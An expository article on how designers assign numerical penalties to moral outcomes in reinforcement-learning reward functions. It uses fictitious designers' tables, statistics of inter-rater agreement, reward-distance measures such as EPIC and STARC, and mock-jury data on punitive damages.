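# How far designers agree when they put numbers on moral outcomes in a reward function

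## What a number attached to a moral outcome does in a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does. The score is the reward, and a reward function is the rule that calculates it from the situation the agent was in, the action it took and the situation that followed. A designer who wants the agent to avoid lying or hurting people will usually have the rule subtract points when those things happen, and must decide how many to subtract for a lie, an injury or a death. Such a number is a moral reward, though in practice it is nearly always a penalty. A designer is anyone who sets one, whether in code, a table of weights or a marking scheme.

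It is unclear how closely competent people would agree if each set these numbers alone, because nobody seems to have tested this directly by having several designers score the same moral outcomes for the same learning agent. The evidence comes from related work on psychometrics, mock juries, charity evaluation, driving rewards, data annotation, and the rubrics now used to train and test language models. How much any disagreement matters depends on what the number does inside a reward function, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

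### From reward to behaviour

A policy is the agent's way of acting: for every state it might be in, a probability for each action. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define the return of one run through a task, an episode, as the plain sum of the rewards along the way. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over all the luck in the environment:

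J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the common variant with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. With or without discounting, moral penalties and task rewards go into the same sum. Without discounting, six task rewards of 10 more than offset a penalty of 50.

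Changing the reward function is the most common technique in machine ethics research that uses reinforcement learning. A systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), lists 22 articles that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy function. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, say that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined the philosophical literature in the field.

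The simplest form of the technique appears in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026). The agents play the game Craftax, and the reward at each step is r_ext + r_eth, the game's own score plus an ethical term. The ethical term is −10 for killing a cow, a bat or a snail in one version, and −10 for each unit of wood past a budget of eight in another. The effect of the penalty also depends on whether the episode continues after a violation. Under one regime the episode stops at the first violation, so an agent that kills an animal loses 10 points plus everything it would have earned afterwards; under another the episode continues and the agent loses only the 10 points.

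Changing only the size of a penalty can change behaviour a good deal. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains therapy chatbots on a reward for clinical skill minus a safety penalty with weight λ. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with λ at 0 and 0.13 with λ at 0.1. In *RLVP* (2026), a harm penalty cut a language-model agent's harmful actions roughly sixfold with no statistically detectable loss of task success. The model was small and completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about how much task success a more capable agent would lose.

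A larger penalty does not always have a stronger effect in training. *TAP* (2026) examines GRPO, a training method that has a model attempt the same task several times, then standardises the rewards within that group by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If eight attempts earn equal rewards, except that one is also penalised for killing somebody, that attempt's standardised score is −2.65 whether the penalty is 30 or 2,000. *TAP* reports that a larger penalty reduced violations in some cases but did not make the agent check more often before acting. The full size of the penalty still affects which policy has the highest expected return.

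### Three designers and their scales

Suppose three designers set penalties for the same agent, which earns 10 for finishing its task. The figures are fictitious.

| Outcome | Designer A | Designer B | Designer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Lying | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Destroying property | −5 | −10 | −3 |
| Injuring someone | −50 | −100 | −10 |
| Killing someone | −1,000 | −2,000 | −30 |

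All three designers make the same ordinal judgements, of which outcome is worse, but their cardinal judgements, of how much worse, differ. Each column implies an exchange rate, the number of units of one outcome that equal one unit of another. For A, a death equals 20 injuries or 1,000 lies. B's rates among the wrongs are the same as A's because each of B's penalties is double A's. This is a level difference. For C, a death equals 3 injuries or 30 lies. C's penalties start where A's do but rise much more slowly (they are very roughly the square roots of A's). This is mostly a stretch difference, meaning that A spreads mild and grave outcomes further apart than C does.

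What these differences mean depends on the kind of scale the numbers form. The usual terms come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the psychologist Stevens (1946), which sorts scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. An ordinal scale, like the hardness scale for minerals, gives only an order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps, but its zero is a convention. Celsius, for example, converts to Fahrenheit by multiplying and then adding, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a real zero and allows only multiplication, as in converting feet to inches. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. Critics such as Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using the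 scheme as a guide for statistical software, but it is good enough for interpreting a penalty.

Ordinal numbers, which only rank outcomes, are not enough to guide an agent that faces chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A coin-flip between outcomes scored 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the 2.5 average of a coin-flip between 0 and 5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four outcomes keep the same order, but the second coin-flip now averages 5 and beats the first. An agent that maximises expected return averages outcomes in this way, so it acts on the gaps between a designer's numbers even if the designer didn't intend those gaps to mean anything.

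### Changes that matter and changes that do not

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies each policy's expected return by that constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. If B had also doubled the task reward, to 20, the best policies for A's and B's agents would be the same.

But B left the task reward at 10, and scaling only the moral penalties changes how much task reward it takes to offset a wrong. If a lie earns an extra 1.5 points of task reward, A's agent gains a net half point by lying, while B's loses half a point.

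Adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change which policies are optimal when episodes never end, because it adds c/(1−γ) to every policy's return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly lists constant shifts among the changes that preserve optimal policies. When episodes do end, the constant can change which policy is optimal, because an episode of n steps gains n times c (ignoring discounting), and n depends on what the agent does.

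Per-step constants are common. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, gives +100 for reaching the goal, −100 if the agent comes to harm, and −0.1 for an ordinary step. Suppose designer A's reward function also gives −0.1 per step, and the agent can finish its task either honestly in 30 steps or by lying in 10. Without the step penalty, the honest route scores 10 and the dishonest one scores 9. With it, the honest route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the dishonest one scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so the agent now lies even though the penalty for lying hasn't changed.

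Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that utilities, which give the values of whole histories or gambles over them, can be multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added without changing the preferences they express. Step-by-step rewards can also be multiplied by a positive constant, but when histories can have any finite length, adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences. Rewards are therefore on what Stevens called a ratio scale, and the designer's choice of zero is part of the specification.

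### What "ten times worse" means

An exchange rate of ten can sound like a figure of speech. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, turns it into something one can test. The theory rests on four axioms about preferences. Completeness says that a person can compare any two prospects, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence says that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference alone. The fourth, continuity, does the work here. Take a worst outcome w, a middling outcome m and a best outcome b. Continuity says there is some probability p at which a person is indifferent between m for certain and a gamble that yields w with probability p and b otherwise. In utilities:

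u(m) = p·u(w) + (1 − p)·u(b)

and therefore

p = [u(b) − u(m)] / [u(b) − u(w)]

This p is the indifference probability, the chance of the bad result at which the gamble is as good as the safe alternative. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, doesn't change p. If b is "nobody comes to harm", with a value of zero, then p is the penalty for m divided by the penalty for w, which is one over the exchange rate.

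"Killing is ten times worse than injuring" means that someone choosing between one certain injury and a gamble that either kills or harms nobody would take the gamble if the chance of death were below 10%, refuse it if the chance were above 10%, and be indifferent at exactly 10%. For A the indifference probability is 50/1,000, or 5%. For B it is 100/2,000, also 5%, and for C it is 10/30, about 33%. Bowling and colleagues show how to state such a rate without any certain option. At A's rate of 20, a 20/21 chance of an injury is exactly as bad as a 1/21 chance of a death.

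The probabilities can also be multiplied together. A's numbers make a lie as bad as a 1-in-5 chance of destroying property, property damage as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of an injury, and an injury as bad as a 1-in-20 chance of a death, so one lie is as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone. For C the figure is 1 in 30. C's agent would therefore rather take a 3% risk of killing someone than tell one lie, a preference that few people who chose the values 1, 3, 10 and 30 would endorse.

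Some people refuse to name an indifference probability when one of the outcomes is a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance of death for a modest prize. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that taking such risks does not show it would be irrational to refuse them. He also shows that the refusal conflicts with two other assumptions. Suppose outcomes are ranked from worst to best, and a person accepts an indifference probability for any three neighbours in the ranking. Suppose the person also accepts that better odds can always make up for a slightly worse bad result. Step by step, these assumptions lead to an indifference probability for the worst outcome as well. The way to avoid this conclusion is to draw a line below which outcomes count as catastrophic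 and to refuse the step across it.

That position is coherent, but no penalty can express it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove that if even a tiny chance of some outcome makes a prospect worse than every safe one, the preference violates continuity and a single number per step cannot represent it. Representing it takes two numbers, compared in strict order. Prospects are ranked first by the probability of staying safe, and the ordinary reward only breaks ties. A designer who thinks of killing this way but gives it a penalty of −1,000 has written a reward function that does not represent their view.

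### Why the numbers differ, and whether any are right

The gap between A and C could have several causes, which call for different remedies. They may hold different values, and C may really think a death is only three times as bad as an injury. They may agree about the outcomes but use the scale differently, for example if C is used to marking schemes that stop at 30. The gap may also come from error, since people slip or fail to see what their numbers imply. The same person may even give a different number when asked again, which is occasion error.

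Indifference probabilities help to distinguish habits of notation, disagreements about values, and errors. A researcher can ask C what chance of a death would be as bad as a certain injury. An answer near 5% suggests that C agrees with A and that the 30 was a habit of notation. An answer near a third suggests a real disagreement about values, and an answer that changes from week to week suggests error. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people can share every preference, including preferences about gambles, and still not be comparable in how strongly they feel. So B's doubled penalties are not evidence that B cares more about death than A does, unless the 10 points for the task mean the same to both.

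Designers may be answering different questions when they choose these numbers. One may ask how bad an outcome is, and another what number will make the agent stop. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method, ethical embedding, that sets the moral weight to the smallest value that still guarantees ethical behaviour. *TherapyGym* uses a λ of 0.1 because weights of 0.2 and 1.0 often destabilised training. Neither procedure measures how bad anything is, so a reader who took the resulting numbers for moral judgements would wrongly conclude that the designers disagree about morality.

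Even if designers agreed on their numbers, the numbers could still be wrong. Inter-designer reliability, which standard statistics can measure, is how closely independently set numbers for the same outcomes match. Validity is whether those numbers are right. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and calculated the crash rate at which each rates driving and staying parked equally. They compared these rates with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. None of the nine required safer driving than that, and even the strictest would favour driving over staying parked for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.) The nine differ from one another, but they all tolerate too many crashes, so averaging them would not have helped.

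Knox and colleagues could see the mistake because the police keep accident figures. There is no such record of how many lies are as bad as an injury, so a designer checking a moral penalty has little to compare it with except people's considered judgements about gambles like the ones above.

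## How agreement between designers is measured

Statisticians can measure how far designers agree with one another even without a list of correct penalties. They have several measures, mostly developed for exam markers, doctors and people who code texts. These can give very different results for the same numbers, as designers A, B and C show. Ignoring the minus signs, A's penalties from lying to killing are 1, 5, 50 and 1,000, B's are double those, and C's are 1, 3, 10 and 30.

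### Order and correlation

Kendall's W measures agreement on order alone. Rank each designer's penalties from 1 for the mildest outcome to n for the gravest, then add up the ranks that each outcome receives:

W = 12S / [k²(n³ − n)]

Here k is the number of designers, n is the number of outcomes, and S is the sum of the squared gaps between each outcome's rank total and the average rank total. W runs from 0 (no shared order) to 1 (every designer gives the same order). The rank totals in the example are 3, 6, 9 and 12, with an average of 7.5, so S is 45 and W is 540/540 = 1. W depends only on rank order, so it would still be 1 if C raised the penalty for killing from 30 to 30 billion.

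The Pearson correlation, r, does use the sizes. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one designer's numbers are plotted against another's. Between A and C it is about 0.97, even though A treats a death as 1,000 lies and C treats it as 30. r can be this high because multiplying a designer's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change it. The best line for converting C's numbers to A's multiplies by roughly 36 and subtracts roughly 131. It turns C's 30 for a death into about 950, close to A's figure, but it turns C's 1 for a lie into −95, which would be a large bonus for lying. In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) examined 88 ways of comparing two sets of ratings, using data on people's emotions, and advise against the Pearson correlation.

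### Agreement on size

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in the numbers that comes from real differences between outcomes and not from differences between designers. It starts from three mean squares, which are measures of spread. MS_R is for the outcomes' averages, MS_C is for the designers' averages, and MS_E is for whatever remains after accounting for both. The consistency form is

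ICC(consistency) = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E]

and the absolute-agreement form, which Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, uses for exam marks, adds a term for the designers' averages:

ICC(absolute) = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_C − MS_E)]

The consistency form ignores a constant that one designer adds to every number, while the absolute form counts it as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency value above the absolute one is a sign of systematic differences between raters. The appropriate form depends on the use. In an example from *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for choosing the highest-rated faces but not for choosing faces above a fixed score. A penalty is more like the second case, because it competes with a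 fixed task reward.

For all three designers, the consistency ICC is 0.42 and the absolute ICC is 0.41. For A and C alone, the consistency ICC is 0.05, although their Pearson correlation is 0.97. A and B have identical exchange rates among the wrongs, but their consistency ICC is 0.80 because B multiplied A's numbers, and the consistency ICC ignores only differences that come from adding a constant. Neither form of the ICC shows which outcomes the designers disagreed about.

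Krippendorff's alpha takes a different route:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average squared distance between two designers' numbers for the same outcome. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average squared distance between any two numbers in the table, whichever outcomes they belong to. Alpha is 1 when the designers match exactly and about 0 when they agree no better than they would if the numbers were shuffled. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that alpha can be computed with missing data and that the user picks a distance to suit the scale. On an interval scale, the distance between x and y is x − y. On a ratio scale, it is (x − y)/(x + y), so a twofold difference counts the same for lies as for deaths.

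For the three designers, interval alpha is 0.36 and ratio alpha is 0.48. Ratio alpha requires a scale with a true zero, and *Comment on “K-Alpha Calculator”* notes that adding a constant to every rating should change its value. No distance in ratio alpha can exceed 1, so a hundredfold gap and a thousandfold gap count almost equally. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, no version of alpha distinguishes systematic bias from random error. An alpha of 0.4 could therefore mean that three careful people hold different values, or that three people with the same values rated carelessly.

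### Working in logarithms

Deaths dominate every calculation on the raw numbers. A's and B's penalties differ by 1,000 for a death and by 1 for a lie, though B doubled A's number in both cases. Taking logarithms removes this imbalance because equal ratios become equal distances. In base 10, the penalties 1, 10 and 1,000 become 0, 1 and 3, and a doubling adds 0.30 anywhere on the scale. Raw values can also hide large ratios. *On the difficulty to think in ratios* describes an experiment in which a pale red received average ratings of about 0.14 with one method and 3.8 with another. These ratings would look close together on an ordinary graph, although one is almost 30 times the other.

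| Measure | Raw penalties | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation, A and C | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ratio | 0.48 | – |

The same three people can therefore have an agreement of 0.36 or 1.00, depending on how it is measured. The gap between 0.88 and 0.77 in the right-hand column indicates that their numbers differ in overall level. Taking logarithms turned these differences from multiplicative to additive.

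Logarithms have drawbacks too. Zero has no logarithm, so a designer who thinks white lies are harmless and gives them no penalty has to be left out of the calculation. When an agent evaluates a gamble, it averages the raw penalties, not their logarithms. A figure of 0.77 also suggests decent agreement even though A's and C's exchange rates are so far apart, so a study should report those rates as well.

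Logarithms also make it easy to separate the kinds of disagreement. The psychologists Cronbach and Gleser split the gap between two profiles of scores into elevation, scatter and shape, which correspond to level, stretch and pattern here. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, used their indices to compare Spanish teenagers' personalities at 12 and at 15. Let x and y be two designers' log penalties for the same n outcomes, and x̄ and ȳ their averages. Let q_x and q_y be the square roots of the summed squared deviations from each designer's own average. Then

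Σ(x − y)² = n(x̄ − ȳ)² + (q_x − q_y)² + 2·q_x·q_y·(1 − r)

The terms on the right are the level, stretch and pattern differences, in that order.

| Pair | Total squared gap | Level | Stretch | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 2.86 | 1.49 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 4.69 | 3.33 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

A and C disagree a lot about level and stretch, but hardly at all about pattern. The correlation r was so high because it appears only in the pattern term.

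About half of the gap between A and C counts as level, even though both subtract 1 for a lie. This is because the formula measures level at the average of the log penalties, and C's average is lower because C's numbers rise more slowly. If both designers had to use the lie as a modulus, a reference item with a fixed number, the level difference would be zero by construction and nearly all of the gap would be stretch. A claim that designers "mostly differ in level" therefore means little without knowing where the researcher measured level.

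Other fields divide disagreement differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise* describes the scheme of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in which squared system noise equals squared level noise plus squared pattern noise. Their pattern noise includes stretch and occasion error as well as pattern differences in the narrow sense. The name "noise" can mislead, since stable differences may have reasons behind them. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) separates judges' severity from the weight each judge gives to particular qualities of a paper. Similarly, a designer who seems erratic may be adding extra for every irreversible harm.

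### When the outcomes hardly differ

An ICC compares disagreement with the spread of the things people are scoring, so it can fall without anyone disagreeing more. Suppose designers' log penalties scatter around the true panel average for each outcome with a variance of 0.1. If the outcomes range from lying to killing and their averages have a variance of 1.1, roughly as in the example, the ICC is 1.1/(1.1 + 0.1), or about 0.92. If the outcomes are four kinds of lie whose averages have a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.5, even though the designers disagree by the same amount.

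In Lin's study, six set-ups, made from two low-cost language models at three levels of reasoning effort, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six then marked all the answers three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, giving 3,456 marks. Agreement was very high overall. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between the set-ups marking them explained 0.2%.

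On the six questions for which the examiners had published no marking scheme, the ICC was only 0.466, against 0.94 to 0.98 on the others. Lin warns against concluding from this that judges disagree more without a scheme. On a scale where full marks are 1, the highest and lowest judges were 0.080 apart on an average answer to these questions, compared with 0.092 and 0.085 for questions with detailed schemes. The ICC was low because the answers' average marks varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.043 instead of 0.22 or more.

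Those six questions were mostly essays and translations, which means the comparison does not isolate the effect of the marking scheme. So Lin took 12 questions that did have schemes and removed parts of them. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the ICC (0.880 before and 0.888 after). Removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.628. This time the judges' scores did differ more from each other, though scores also varied less from answer to answer. This last condition is the closest to setting moral penalties, which have no official answer, so the very high agreement elsewhere in the study is a poor guide to how well designers would agree.

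A similar case appears in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), which scores language models on several qualities. Its only reliability coefficient below 0.80 was 0.60, for safety calibration, which the paper attributes to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum. Comparing two ICCs for moral penalties therefore requires checking the spread of outcomes first, because a researcher could get a high ICC just by adding an extreme outcome such as genocide to the list.

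### Averages and repeated sessions

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when several people's numbers go into an average:

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

R is the reliability of one person's numbers, and R_k is the reliability of the average of k people's numbers. Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated ratings of how appropriate language learners' requests are. A single human rater has a reliability of 0.69, and the formula gives 0.87 for the average of three raters, which matches the value in the tutorial.

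The formula assumes that extra raters are like the existing ones and that their errors are independent, so it doesn't account for mistakes that all raters share. It also treats real disagreement as error to average away. When the numbers from designers A, B and C are converted to logarithms, the consistency is 0.88 for a single designer, and the formula gives 0.96 for the average of all three. Averaging the logarithms makes a death equal to about 310 lies, a view that none of the three holds. The average is reliable in the sense that another panel drawn from the same kind of people would give a similar one.

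Generalizability theory deals with several sources of variation at once. In a crossed design, every designer scores every outcome on every occasion. Each score is the grand average plus seven effects, and the analysis estimates the variance of each effect.

| Effect | What makes its variance large |
|---|---|
| Outcome (i) | The panel penalises some outcomes much more than others |
| Designer (d) | Some designers are harsher throughout, a level difference |
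| Occasion (o) | The whole panel is harsher in one session |
| Outcome × designer (id) | Stretch and pattern differences that last |
| Outcome × occasion (io) | The panel changes its mind about one outcome |
| Designer × occasion (do) | One designer is harsher in one session |
| Outcome × designer × occasion, with residual (ido,e) | One designer's number for one outcome changes between sessions |

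The variance of the outcomes, σ²_i, is the signal. If n_d designers score the outcomes on n_o occasions, the error that matters for the relative positions of outcomes is

σ²(δ) = σ²_id/n_d + σ²_io/n_o + σ²_ido,e/(n_d·n_o)

and the error in the actual size of the numbers is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²_d/n_d + σ²_o/n_o + σ²_do/(n_d·n_o)

The generalizability coefficient is σ²_i/[σ²_i + σ²(δ)], and the dependability coefficient is σ²_i/[σ²_i + σ²(Δ)]. They correspond to the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC, respectively. With one occasion and no repeats, the generalizability coefficient reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula.

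A single session can't separate a pattern difference from occasion error, because each cell of the table has only one number. Suppose C's 10 for an injury is lower than C's other numbers would suggest. C may think injuries are less serious than other people do, or C may have been tired. The 10 is the same either way, so the analysis can only estimate the sum of σ²_id and σ²_ido,e. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) has to treat the highest interaction as error for the same reason, since its design has 14,400 automated essay scores with one in each cell. Asking the same people again later makes it possible to separate the two. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* did this for values of health states, on three occasions.

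Real data often lack the repeated judgements needed to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had this problem when they analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's medical answers met written criteria. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8%, and the residual for 81.8%. They equate the 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8% with pattern and occasion noise combined. The 2.4% is convincing, but the 81.8% is probably too high, because the model has no term for the individual case and so the residual also contains real differences between good and bad answers. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no judgements the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 60%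 of the total variance of 0.18.

Collecting ratings from different sources improves reliability more than asking the same source repeatedly. In Kishore's simulation, language models also rate the requests, and the ratings from any one combination of model and prompt are very consistent over five runs, with alphas from 0.91 to 0.94. When other models and prompts count as equally acceptable, the coefficient for a single rating is 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two prompts each raise it to 0.88. Kishore also built a bias towards longer answers into the simulated models, and none of the reliability or agreement figures revealed it. A panel of designers could likewise share a bias, for example against vivid harms, and still get excellent scores on every measure above.

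### Comparing whole reward functions

All of these measures compare tables of penalties. But two reward functions can contain quite different numbers and still have the same best policy, as when one is a positive multiple of the other throughout. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. A potential Φ gives every state a number, and shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate. Over a run of T steps nearly all of these additions cancel, because each state's potential comes in on arrival and goes out on departure. What remains is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the part with γ^T shrinks to nothing, and Φ(s_0) depends only on where the agent started, which no policy can change.

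Suppose a fourth designer copies A's table, with no discounting, but also subtracts 20 when the agent picks up a knife and adds 20 back when it puts the knife down. If episodes can only end with the knife down, the total for every complete run matches the total under A's rule. An ICC that included "picking up a knife" as an outcome would record a disagreement of 20 points that makes no difference to the best policy. This kind of addition is called potential shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, cite the proof that any other kind will change the best policies for some reward and some environment.

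They propose a distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores both shaping and scale. The calculation first puts each reward function R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, S′) − R(s, U, S′) − γR(S, U, S′)]

Here a is the action that takes the agent from s to s′. S and S′ are random states and U is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. E is the average over them. If shaping raises the reward for arriving in s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the two cancel. The potential of s cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. Two reward functions that differ only by shaping therefore have the same standard form.

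The next step is to draw many transitions from a "coverage distribution", a chosen mix of situations, and calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms. This removes differences of scale. The distance is

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

Because EPIC relies on a correlation, the choice of situations matters a great deal when penalties span several orders of magnitude. In a one-step choice among the five outcomes in the designers' table, including the 10 points for finishing the task, the standard form only subtracts a constant. With equal weight on all five outcomes, the distance is 0.002 between A and B and 0.23 between A and C. If the agent works somewhere with no risk of injury or death, so that only the task, lies and property damage matter, those distances become 0.07 and 0.06, which puts A slightly closer to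 C than to B. Even with a distance of 0.002 between A and B, their agents behaved differently when a lie earned 1.5 extra points. Gleave and colleagues found EPIC robust to the choice of coverage in their own tests and recommend broad coverage of plausible situations, but that recommendation doesn't settle how much weight a killing should get.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) refines the idea with a distance called Standardised Reward Comparison. It also ignores S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For instance, one designer might subtract 10 for every reckless overtaking, and another might subtract 1,000 only if the overtaking kills somebody. If one in 100 such manoeuvres is fatal, both rules have the same expected penalty, so an agent in that environment would rank all policies the same way under either.

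One version of STARC begins with the standard form

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now the state that the environment actually produces after action a in state s, and V is the expected discounted reward from a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping. The calculation then divides each standard form by its overall size, for example the square root of its summed squares, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. EPIC lacks this property, and can give a positive distance to functions that order every policy identically.

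Tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments compared each distance with the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC.

The improvement depends on knowing how the environment behaves, or at least being able to sample from it. If better brakes made only one reckless overtaking in 1,000 fatal, the two driving designers would no longer agree, and their STARC distance would change even though neither had changed a number. Estimates can also be rough outside small environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself, when the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the alternatives as expected, with the shaped copy closest and the exact opposite furthest away, at about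 1.7.

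## Why people agree on the order of wrongs and disagree on the size

Measuring agreement requires data in which many people have independently scored the same wrongs. For moral penalties, the closest data come from research on American juries. In most US states, a jury can make a defendant pay punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation meant to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. Jurors must translate their sense of how badly someone behaved into dollars. The dollar scale has a real zero, no upper limit and no agreed unit of blame, much like the scale on which a designer sets a penalty.

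### The mock-jury experiment

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied how people convert outrage into punitive damages. They also explained the work to lawyers in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. Each person read ten short cases in which an injured customer was suing a company, and was told to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. Every case had versions with a medium-sized and a large company, and four cases also varied whether the injury was milder or more severe, for 28 versions in all.

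Each participant answered only one kind of question. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, others rated how severely it deserved punishment, and the rest named a sum in punitive damages. Both ratings used a category scale from 0 to 6 with labelled ends, while the dollar amounts used a magnitude scale.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each of the 28 versions and taking the median as the verdict. They repeated this 60 times for each kind of question and correlated every pair of runs. A high correlation means the cases come out in much the same relative positions regardless of who is on the jury.

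| Question | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 | One juror (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | .87 | .95 | 0.36 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | .89 | .97 | 0.40 |
| Punitive damages in dollars | .42 | .80 | 0.06 |

The estimates for one juror come from running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards:

R = R_k / [k − (k − 1)R_k]

For punishment this is 0.89/(12 − 11 × 0.89), or about 0.40. For dollars it is 0.42/(12 − 11 × 0.42), or about 0.06.

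These estimates are rough, because the formula is for means and the simulated verdicts are medians. Applying the formula to 30 jurors gives 0.95 for punishment, close to the simulation's 0.97, but only 0.64 for dollars, well below the simulation's 0.80. Medians probably settle down faster than means as jurors are added, because a few enormous awards hardly move them. Still, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) got a similar result with a different method in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*. They calculated that differences between the cases accounted for 49% of the variance in individual answers for punishment, 29% for outrage and only 6% for dollars, which makes one person's dollar figure very weak evidence about how bad the case was.

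The simulated verdicts varied widely in size. The version with the harshest punishment ratings, averaging 5.1 out of 6, had a median verdict of $2 million, with a 95% range of $500,000 to $15 million. For a middling case with an average rating of 3.3, the range was $100,000 to $1 million.

Exxon helped pay for the experiment, although Sunstein and colleagues write that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. The US Supreme Court later considered a punitive award against Exxon over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In a 2008 footnote, quoted in the blog post *Exxon-tainted research?*, the Court declined to rely on this research because of the funding. *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping* (2010) objects that courts should judge a study by its reliability, validity and transparency, not solely by who paid for it.

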